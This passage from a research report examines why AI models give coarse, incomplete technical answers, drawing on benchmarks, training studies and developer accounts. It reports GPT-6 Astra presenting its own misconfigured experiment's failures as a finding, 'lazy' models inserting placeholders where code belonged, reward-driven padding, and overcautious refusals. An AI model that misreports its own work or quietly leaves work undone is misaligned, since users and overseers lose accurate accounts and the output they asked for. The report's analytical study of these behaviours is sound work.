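When the model was told the gap, its question or instruction succeeded in 80.6% of real cases, compared with 13.6% when it had to find the gap itself. A question or instruction succeeded only if it addressed the right gap, asked for enough information to close it, and did not assume an answer.

In most of the remaining failures, the model asked for too little information. One description of a forecasting method didn't specify how to feed in outside data. GPT-5.6 Sol asked which of two inputs should receive the data, but one possible answer also required choosing another setting, which it didn't ask about, so a full answer to its question could still have left the method incomplete.

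A better example came from DeepSeek-V3.2. A paper compared two networks and matched their sizes by counting "activated parameters" without defining the term. The model generated a question that requested the definition and listed the parts of the network that might count, and any direct answer would have settled the matter.

The 80.6% also depends on somebody having the answer and giving it. In a smaller test with 20 created gaps, GPT-5.6 Sol knew what was missing and had to find it in the original paper. It found the right detail in nine cases, but cited a supporting passage in only five of those.

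Ma and colleagues next tested what happens when the model has the answer. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 50 descriptions with real gaps and asked it to turn each one into a specification ready for implementation. Human annotators judged 14% of the specifications ready when the model worked from the description alone, and 98% when it also received the gap, the question and the answer. This increase is unsurprising because the prompt now contained the missing detail, but it confirms that the model can write a complete specification once it has the facts.

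The model recovered the missing detail in 14% of cases, and annotators found unsupported choices in only 6% of the specifications. So in at least 80% of cases it seems to have left the decision open, even though the request was for something ready to implement.

Code doesn't allow that. In a test with 20 created gaps, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs from specifications produced with and without the answer.

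| Programs out of 20 | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 14 | 19 |
| Passed all tests | 9 | 17 |
| Implemented the intended detail | 6 | 18 |

Without the answer, at least eight programs ran but did not do what the method's authors intended, often because the model had filled the gap with a plausible default. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, a system that carried out research ideas automatically also produced code that ran but often skipped or changed steps of the proposed method.

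These tests are harsh in that only the original authors' choice counts as correct, and a model can't reliably deduce a choice that the text leaves open. A developer who wants a new webhook service would accept any sensible retry schedule, so the model could pick one. The 14% therefore probably underestimates how often a model could write a usable plan for a new system. But the model rarely picked anything in these tests, and the experiments don't show that it would do so more readily for a design of its own.

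### Gaps in model-written proposals

Ma and colleagues examined the 24 model-written proposals from the execution study to see whether models leave such gaps in their own plans. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked for one gap in each proposal, and a second pass discarded any that the proposal resolved elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8 then searched the finished paper and code for the point where the researcher had made the missing decision. One of the benchmark's authors checked the remaining gaps and confirmed seven, each in a different proposal.

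One proposal relied on an "Empathy Quotient" for generated text without explaining how to calculate it. The researcher who carried it out had another model score the text against three statements about empathy and averaged the results. Another proposal sorted sentences by low, medium and high confidence but didn't define the boundaries between them. The researcher looked at some early outputs and chose thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Other researchers could easily have made different choices and ended up testing a different method.

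Seven out of 24 is 29%, but with so few proposals the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%. The true share may well be toward or above the upper end, because the search considered only one possible gap per proposal and used models, which often miss gaps. It also counted a gap only if the finished project showed how the researcher had filled it. The proposals date from 2024, so newer models may leave fewer or different gaps.

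Ma and colleagues didn't search the execution study's 19 human proposals for gaps, so their check has no human baseline. The human proposals might have had just as many gaps, given how often the researchers had to fill in prompt details for human ideas. The seven cases are good evidence that model-written plans can leave important decisions open, but they don't show whether models do this more than people.

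It's also unclear how well these figures apply to engineering. The proposals are all about prompting, and the benchmark's gaps come from machine-learning research. A software team can often ask the customer what they want or look up how an existing system behaves. But its plans may have many decisions that depend on each other, while almost every description in the benchmark has just one gap.

### Current models on real work

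Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models by the standards the group applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that if a human employee had submitted this work, all of it would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

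The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing experiments that somebody could act on, which resembles the problem of coarse answers. Hong and colleagues don't say whether this was because the plans left decisions open. A plan can also be impractical because it costs too much or tests the wrong thing.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models and found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to recognize the most important findings. These are mainly problems of judgment, and asking for more implementation detail wouldn't necessarily fix them.

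In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Because the token limit was already decided, two competent implementers would have built the same faulty experiment. If such a number is written into the plan, a reviewer can at least catch the mistake before anyone runs the experiment.

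## Training studies and theory on why the default is coarse

In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol usually left missing decisions open, even when asked for a complete specification. Post-training is a likely cause because it shapes much of a model's style, including how long its answers are and how readily it commits to a choice. But most training studies measure length or factual accuracy, so using them to explain why a model leaves decisions open is partly guesswork.

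### Example answers as a ceiling

If no example answer in post-training is longer than a few pages, the model may not learn to write anything longer, even if it saw whole books in pre-training.

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words. All of them stopped at about 2,000 words, though none had reached its output limit. To find out why, they trained the same small model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of about 180,000 example answers, each with a different cap on answer length.

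| Longest example answer | Share of examples kept | Longest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The caps changed the amount of training data as well as its length, but the amount can't explain the last step. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 2% of the examples, and the longest answers doubled in length. A more serious problem is that people who get long answers have probably asked for them more often, so removing those examples may also have removed the model's practice at following length instructions. Training on the same requests with full and shortened answers would separate the effect of answer length from the effect of that practice.

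Bai and colleagues then did the reverse by adding 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, which GPT-4o had written section by section. The resulting models could write more than 10,000 words, which is good evidence that training on longer examples raises the maximum output length. Pre-training may matter too, since Zhang and colleagues saw a base model refuse long requests.

*WritingBench* (2025) found that most models still stopped at around 3,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning can also get models past this limit, without long examples. The model writes several answers to a request, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Wu, Bai and colleagues used this method in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), starting from a base model and giving it no example answers. Another model estimated a suitable length range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word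 essay. An answer in that range got the full length score, and an answer half as long as the minimum got half.

Writing quality and format counted as much as length. The format score also penalized repetition, because a model can otherwise reach a target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph. In comparisons with other models' answers, the trained model rose from 200 to over 600 on a chess-style rating scale. A version that planned before writing reached about 1,200.

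The ceiling explains why older models cut long documents short, but not the webhook answer, which was far below any of these limits. Example answers could have caused that one only if models copy the level of detail in their examples as well as the length. That's plausible, but Bai and colleagues didn't vary detail while holding length constant.

### Rewards that favor length

After training a model on example answers, developers usually train it on people's preferences. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its scores then guide reinforcement learning. If raters tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

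Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from this training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, then repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models judged the resulting answers against those from before the reinforcement learning.

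| Preferences used | Average tokens, before and after | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length-only reward | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human raters | 100, 230 | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 203, 257 | 58% | 59% | 53% |
| Dialogue, machine-made preferences | 59, 94 | 63% | 64% | 27% |

On two of the three sets, most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Technical questions were the exception, perhaps because content matters more there. But the technical answers were already close to the length limit, so they couldn't get much longer.

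The length-only reward did nearly as well as the learned one, but this doesn't mean that the judges simply liked longer text. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the model before this training won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a second part of the training objective, which keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, prevented repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers by adding description.

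The raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward models amplified that preference. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the general questions so that length no longer predicted the preferred answer, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions it fell from 70% to 61.9%, so the model had learned something besides length.

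These models are old and small, but the mechanism is consistent with Hu and colleagues' 2026 study, in which hardware engineers found most model answers redundant and about half incomplete. A reward for length favors adding background and alternative solutions as well as details like a retry schedule, and background is easier to write. But a length reward alone would explain only long coarse answers, not short ones.

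### Corrections and penalties for length

Developers have tried to train away the padding, but this is difficult because some of the preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favor detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and sometimes ask for them. A correction that removes the reward for length may also remove some of the reward for detail.

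Early length penalties often failed. In two of the three settings that Singhal and colleagues tried, the reward stopped improving during training. In the third, dialogue, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred them to answers trained without the penalty only 44% of the time.

Some newer reward models have overcorrected for the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, pairing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often at both lengths. An older model favored the long version, but several recent ones, whose developers had filtered the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, penalized it and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a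 long correct one.

This could push a chat model toward brief answers, but Fein and colleagues tested padding by having a model make the correct solution wordier without adding anything the problem required. We can't tell from this whether the reward models would also give lower scores to a long answer that settles twelve decisions.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, followed a length penalty through to the trained model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward

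reward model's score − c × (tokens / 100)

and set c to 0, 4 or 8. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With c at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. They repeated the training four times at each setting, but with only one small model.

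Under this formula, such a penalty could train a model to leave out decisions. At c = 4, a 40-token sentence giving the retry schedule lowers the reward by 1.6 points. Including it increases the total reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that, and a reward model that can't distinguish "retries with exponential backoff" from an actual schedule won't raise the score at all. This is an inference, because Lamparth and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, not the completeness of technical plans. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

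### Shorter reasoning and the final answer

In 2025 and 2026, much of the work on brevity concerned reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the simplest method, which gives a correct output a reward of 1 minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong output 0. Used naively, this method often lowers performance.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three other ways of applying the pressure:

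- ThinkPrune cuts the output off at a fixed number of tokens before scoring it.
- L1 puts a target length in the request and penalizes the model for missing it in either direction.
- A group penalty, which the developers of the Kimi models introduced, compares each output's length with other attempts at the same problem. It never rewards a wrong answer for being short.

The final answer to a math problem may be a single number, and a reward that checks only that number gives no credit for explaining it. A model that learned to leave out explanations this way might do the same on design requests, doing the work in its notes and reporting only a summary. However, the few measurements of final answers don't show this happening.

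*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) tracked the lengths of the notes and the visible answer separately during training on general requests. Without a length penalty, the answer grew rapidly while the notes stayed about the same length, which the paper attributes to a reward that favored long answers. With a penalty, both grew moderately, and the final answers were shorter than without it.

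Reasoning doesn't seem to shorten answers either. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) switched it on in Qwen3 models. The median answer length barely changed for the larger models, and the smallest model's answers grew by 16 words. Neither study counted decisions, so answers could have become more or less specific without changing length.

### When a wrong detail costs more than a missing one

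A model might also leave out details because training punishes errors more than omissions. Suppose that a grader awards 1 point for each correct detail, deducts λ points for each wrong one, and gives 0 for a detail that the answer leaves out. If the model is right with probability p, stating the detail earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Leaving it out earns 0, so the detail is worth stating only if p − λ(1 − p) > 0. Rearranging gives

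p > λ / (1 + λ)

At λ = 4, the model should state a detail only if it is more than 80% sure. At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and at λ = 0 even a wild guess is worth making. This reward is an illustration, and no developer is known to use exactly this one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose the same rule for tests, in different notation. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake.

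The rule can also favor a vague answer over a precise one. Suppose a developer asks how long an existing service waits before a request times out. The model assigns a 60% probability to 10 seconds and a 95% probability to anything under a minute, and the vaguer answer is worth 0.3 points if correct. At λ = 4, the vague answer scores higher on average, with 0.085 points against −1.0 for the precise one. The order reverses at λ = 0, where the precise answer averages 0.6 points and the vague one 0.285.

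Whether a model should guess at details therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that in most popular tests it is zero. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer, an "I don't know" or an answer that leaves out doubtful details. A model tuned to score well on them should give a precise answer even when it has to guess.

### Models' default answers to factual questions

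Models mostly guess at details they don't know. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) reports that ChatGPT, asked three times for an economist's date of birth, gave three different days in 1958. The year was right, and a model that matched its precision to its knowledge would have given only the year.

Yona and colleagues built a test called GRANOLA QA that accepts answers at several levels of detail, such as a building, its city or its country. If models were already being vague when unsure, accepting vaguer answers should raise their scores a lot. For Google's PaLM 2 models, scores rose by only about 5 percentage points, because the wrong answers were usually specific. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common. With this method, accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by nearly 20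 points.

Small recent models still have the same tendency. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four models when and where well-known people were born and died. Shortening Ministral 3 3B's dates to just the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. When the model was asked to be only as precise as it could reliably be, its accuracy rose by just one percentage point.

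But the models could learn to be vaguer. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and trained the model to give the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported. If the samples disagreed too much, it learned to say it didn't know. They also trained it on other kinds of questions, using a test of which answers it could recognize. All four models then gave vaguer answers more often where they had been unsure before training, even on types of questions they hadn't trained on. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, also replaced many of its "don't know" answers with wrong ones, so the method doesn't reliably make a model more cautious.

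In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier model, Gemma 27B, could decline to answer. By default it declined only when its confidence fell below about 39%. In the formula above, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.63, so the model behaved as if the penalty for a mistake were smaller than the reward for a correct answer. The conversion assumes the model's confidence matches how often it is right. When the request stated a threshold, Gemma followed it only partly.

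Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers seems to strengthen this boldness. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models often stop refusing after such training and attempt far more questions.

For single facts, models usually err by being too specific. A technical plan may be different because the model can leave out a decision without appearing to dodge the question. Reward models may encourage this. All five that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that began "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when it carried this phrase. A chat model penalized for expressing doubt can state a doubtful detail without hedging or leave it out, and readers of a long answer may not notice the omission.

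### What training for accuracy does to detail

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test of whether penalizing errors removes detail. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer false claims in long answers, and counted the claims that a web search supported. Precision is the share of an answer's claims with this support.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
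|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Examples chosen for precision | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The first method trained the model on the most precise of ten answers it wrote to each question. This cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, as the threshold rule would predict, because an answer can most easily be precise by saying less. The examples also taught the model to reason before answering, which may have contributed to the drop.

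Reinforcement learning on precision alone had the opposite effect and raised the number of supported claims to 30.0. This conflicts with the warning in the paper's introduction that such a reward makes answers shorter and less detailed. Some of the extra claims were irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about his work and listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance mostly solved this and kept nearly all of the extra detail.

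Other accuracy training has made answers vaguer. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two people rated how detailed biographies were without checking their accuracy. Biographies from the model trained for accuracy still had some details but were vaguer overall than the originals. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model to drop its least certain details when the request sets a higher standard of accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested.

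*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* describes a method that splits an answer into individual claims, asks the model how sure it is of each, and replaces the doubtful ones with the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. For example, a false claim that a telescope took the "very first" pictures of a planet outside the solar system becomes a true claim that it took pictures of one. This gave a better balance of accuracy and retained information than deleting the doubtful claims. But a developer has to add this procedure separately, so it doesn't explain why a chat model is vague by default.

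It's also unclear how far this applies to design. A date of birth has one right answer, but a new webhook service could reasonably use a timeout of 10 seconds or 30. If a grader accepts any sensible timeout, p is close to 1, and under the rule the model should state one. The penalty would matter only if graders marked down choices they would have made differently, or if the model had to state facts about systems it couldn't see.

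### Decisions that the request leaves open

Some answers are coarse because the request didn't give enough information. The developer in the webhook example didn't say how many events the service would handle or how long customers' servers might be down. The model could ask, choose values and state them as assumptions, or write something general enough to fit every case.

Training does little to encourage a model to ask clarifying questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for requests for clarification. Suppose a guess satisfies the user 30% of the time, and asking one question first would raise this to 90%. A grader who scores only the first reply gives the guess an average of 0.3 and the question 0, even though the user would gladly have answered it. Studies of preference training, including one by Lamparth and colleagues, commonly simplify it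 to a single request followed by a single scored answer.

Wu and colleagues, for example, instructed LongWriter-Zero to handle an ambiguous writing request by asking itself clarifying questions in its notes and then writing the finished piece. This made sense because they were training it to write long documents, but the model got no practice at asking the user.

A weakness of this explanation is that a model must identify missing information before it can ask for it. GPT-5.6 Sol could usually ask a good question once Ma and colleagues had told it what was missing, but it rarely found the gap itself. Rewarding questions might therefore lead to more questions but not the right ones. The explanation also wouldn't account for why a model leaves out choices it could make without more information, such as whether an identifier belongs to the event or to the delivery.

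### Answers kept general for safety

A few high-level answers are deliberate. Some technical knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses, particularly in biology and computer security, and a general explanation may be harmless when step-by-step instructions are not. OpenAI used to train its models either to answer requests for such knowledge in full or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach that replaced this in GPT-5.

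The training teaches three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests fully. For restricted topics it gives high-level guidance without operational detail, and if it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product as the reward:

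r = h × s

Suppose that a detailed answer to a restricted question has h = 1 and s = 0.2, while an overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The overview scores 0.6 and the detailed answer scores 0.2. For the webhook service, both answers are safe, so s = 1 and the more helpful one scores higher. This reward therefore gives a model no reason to be vague about ordinary engineering unless it misclassifies the request as dangerous.

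Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers judged the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. The requests all came from safety-related conversations, so the results don't show how often safety training affects ordinary technical work.

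Users can often recognize a deliberate overview because it tends to include an acknowledgment that operational detail is missing, a short reason and an offer of safer help. These features appear because the helpfulness score rewards openness and useful alternatives. Later research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) has the same aim, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive suggestions. The webhook answer has none of these signs. Its subject is harmless, and it leaves out detail but reads as if it were complete.

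### Telling the causes apart

Experiments support several of these causes, but almost none of those experiments measured settled decisions. The tests in the right-hand column would measure them, or at least show where the omissions occur.

| Proposed cause | Current support | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Experiments on length; inferred for detail | Models trained on equally long examples with more settled decisions will settle more themselves |
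| Rewards for length | Experiments on length and padding | Removing the reward shortens answers but leaves as many decisions settled |
| Penalties for length | Experiments on length and accuracy; inferred for detail | The same model trained without the penalty settles more decisions |
| Costly errors | Mixed experiments on facts; inferred for designs | Answers omit the decisions the model is least sure of |
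| Not asking | Inferred from how graders score answers | Supplying the missing facts closes only the gaps that depend on them |
| Safety training | Experiments on restricted topics | Gaps cluster in sensitive subjects and are rare in equally difficult harmless ones |

Most of these tests require control over a model's training, but a user can test whether a model leaves out details to avoid errors. For the webhook service, the user would ask about each of the twelve decisions separately, 20 times each in new conversations, and see how often the answers agree. If the original overview left out mainly the decisions on which the 20 answers differ, uncertainty is a plausible cause. If it also left out decisions that the model makes the same way every time, something else is causing those omissions.

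Agreement is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times. The system instruction also has to stay the same throughout, because a developer's instruction to be brief could cause the same omissions even if training did not.

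## Developers' reports on terse and incomplete answers in their products

A developer can make a model's answers shorter or less complete without retraining it, by changing the system instruction or a default setting. Users see only the answers, so they often can't tell whether the product changed or they asked for something harder, but the developer can check. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded publicly to waves of complaints, though in very different amounts of detail.

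### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In November 2023, users began reporting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was leaving work unfinished. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a startup founder, Matthew Wensing, who asked for about 50 lines of code and got a few examples to use as a template. Digital Trends reprinted another user's complaint that a request for a table produced only the first three lines. Programmers also found placeholder comments such as "add logic here" where the code should have been.

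These gaps are at least easy to spot, unlike the ones in the webhook answer.

OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints on December 8 in a post from the ChatGPT account. The company said it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". In a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, OpenAI added that only some prompts might be affected, and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice. This is plausible and would explain why complaints kept growing weeks after the last update.

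Two OpenAI employees blamed a known software bug for some of the cases, according to Matsakis. She also points out that shorter answers save OpenAI money. The company had just suspended new subscriptions because it was short of capacity, but she found no evidence that it was shortening answers deliberately. Some users suspected that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people work less in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that one developer found answers were 5% shorter when the model was told it was December instead of May, but it calls the theory unproven. Even if the effect was real, a 5% reduction is far too small to explain why the model would return a template instead of 50 lines of code.

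OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (January 25, 2024) announced a new version, gpt-4-0125-preview, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The announcement included no measurements, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't explain what it had fixed. OpenAI's chief executive gave a similar assurance in February, as Nagpaul (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*.

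### Aider's laziness benchmark

Aider is a programming tool that sends a user's code to a model and applies the edits that come back. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 tasks, taken from nine popular open-source Python projects and designed to provoke lazy answers. Each task requires the model to move a function out of a class (a bundle of related code) so that it stands on its own. This is mostly cutting and pasting, but the files are large, and a model can give a lazy answer by writing a comment like "include original method body" instead of copying the code.

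A program then checks four things:

- The edited file is valid Python.
- The function now exists outside the class.
- The function is about as long as before, measured in units of program structure.
- The class is still there and has shrunk by about the same amount.

The benchmark compared two formats for the edits. In the older one, the model wrote each block of code to search for and then its replacement. In the new one, it wrote a unified diff, a standard format that marks deleted lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign.

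| Model version | Score, search and replace | Score, unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |

When Aider had GPT-4 Turbo write its edits as diffs, the number of tasks with lazy comments, which stand in for missing code, fell from 12 to 4. Aider's developer suggests that models write diffs more rigorously because diffs are usually read by programs, which are strict about their input. Prompts telling the model to be tireless and diligent were much less effective, and emotional appeals lowered the scores.

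However, less laziness can't explain most of the improvement. GPT-4 Turbo passed about 36 more tasks with diffs, but lazy comments disappeared from only eight. Many of the other failures were probably edits that didn't apply cleanly. The new format also came with instructions to rewrite whole blocks of code, and with software that can apply a diff despite small mistakes. In separate tests, removing those instructions increased editing errors by 30–50%, and switching off that software increased them ninefold.

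The June model's score offers some support for the users who thought GPT-4 had got worse. That model could read only shorter files, so 28% of the tasks were impossible for it. It scored 59% overall, which means it passed about four-fifths of the tasks it could attempt, while the November model passed 61% of all tasks. But the tasks the June model couldn't attempt had the longest files and were probably the hardest, so the comparison is biased towards the older model.

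OpenAI's January update may not have helped. A user on the forum of the code editor Cursor reported that Aider's follow-up test had found more laziness. The next version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, scored 34% on the refactoring tasks and was the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models, according to a summary by Best of AI. The update may have helped with different requests that OpenAI tested, but nobody outside the company can tell without published results.

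Moving a function involves almost no design decisions, so this benchmark measures whether a model writes out everything it was asked for. Any code the model leaves out is already in its input. A coarse design is missing decisions that somebody still has to make, and a stricter output format can't supply them.

### An instruction to be brief in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, which lets Claude read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. In March and April 2026, users complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

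| Change | Dates in effect | Models affected | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent to users |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

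Only the last change targeted the length of the text. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system instruction that limited text between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail."

Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system instruction to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

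This is better evidence than anything from the GPT-4 episode, because Anthropic could compare the same models with and without particular lines in the prompt. The evidence is still limited, though. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, and when a company runs many evaluations, one score may drop by chance, although a drop in both models makes this less likely. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt results in combination with other prompt changes, so we can't attribute the whole 3% drop to one sentence.

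Surprisingly, the instruction affected the code even though it limited only the surrounding text. The models may have used the text between actions to reason, and 25 words may have left too little room for that. Anthropic does say that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, but the account includes no test of this explanation.

The evaluations don't show how the limit affected designs and plans. The 89-word webhook answer would have fit under the limit, but an answer that settled all twelve decisions probably would not. The exception for tasks that need more detail should have covered such a request if the model recognized the need. A model that often judges incomplete descriptions ready to implement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the tests by Ma and colleagues, might not have recognized it.

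The instruction can explain only some of the complaints, because it was in effect for four days and Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March. Someone who got poor results on April 1 could have been affected by the lower effort setting, the bug or both. The instruction didn't overlap with either, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the day the instruction took effect, so complaints from that week could also have been about the new model.

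The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic's staff and tests couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because many employees used a different version of the product. The API, Anthropic's direct interface for developers, was not affected. A user who suspects that a product's hidden instructions are affecting its answers can therefore send the same request through the API and compare the results, ideally several times with the same model and effort setting.

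InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users raised a problem that Anthropic's account doesn't mention. They said Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. Another user reported that the verbosity instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic's announcement. These are individual reports and don't show how many people were affected.

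Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting to medium, which its own tests had shown to be slightly less capable, because medium was much faster and used less of customers' allowances. The company says it never intentionally makes its models worse, but users who suspect that cost and speed influence the quality of answers are right in this sense. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it, so the default largely determines what people get.

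### What the current settings change

Reasoning effort is now the main setting that developers offer, and people can easily mistake it for a length control. OpenAI calls it `reasoning.effort`, and its *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels from low to max. Anthropic calls it `output_config.effort`. Google calls it `thinkingLevel` in Gemini, according to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual for a programming library that translates one setting into each company's version.

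Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) says that effort affects not only the hidden reasoning but also how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Its effect on the length of the visible answer varies by model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that lowering effort doesn't reliably shorten answers from Claude Opus 5, and recommends asking for brevity in the prompt instead. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model writes fewer progress updates during long tasks, especially at high effort, and that its final message may cover only the last step.

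Raising the effort setting is reasonable if an answer seems badly thought out, but it may not produce a fuller explanation. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends high effort for most tasks and the next level up for the most demanding work.

A separate setting, the output limit, determines when the software cuts an answer off. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens, far more than any ordinary design needs. In Anthropic's API, the limit (`max_tokens`) covers both the reasoning and the answer, so long reasoning can use up the space for the answer, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 in Vasileva's tests.

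When an answer is cut off at the token limit, the API reports `max_tokens` as the reason it stopped. Anthropic then advises raising the limit or lowering the effort. The developer can also send back the last part of the answer and ask the model to continue from there. A higher limit won't help if the model ended a short answer on its own.

### What developers advise for complete work

The newest guides focus more on limiting how much models write than on getting them to write more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted responses, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns of long explanations and surveys of options the model won't pursue.

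Anthropic's basic advice for getting complete work is to ask for it. *Prompting best practices* expands the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard" to ask for as many relevant features as possible and a "fully-featured implementation". The expanded prompt should lead to more features, but it doesn't mention any decision the dashboard's builders need to make.

The phrasing of a request can also determine whether the model does the work or only describes it. Anthropic notes that Claude may respond to "can you suggest some changes" with suggestions, and advises users who want the code edited to write "change this function". GPT-6 Astra can stop to ask a question when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI offers a prompt that tells the model not to stop at a plan or settle for a partial or "helpful enough" solution.

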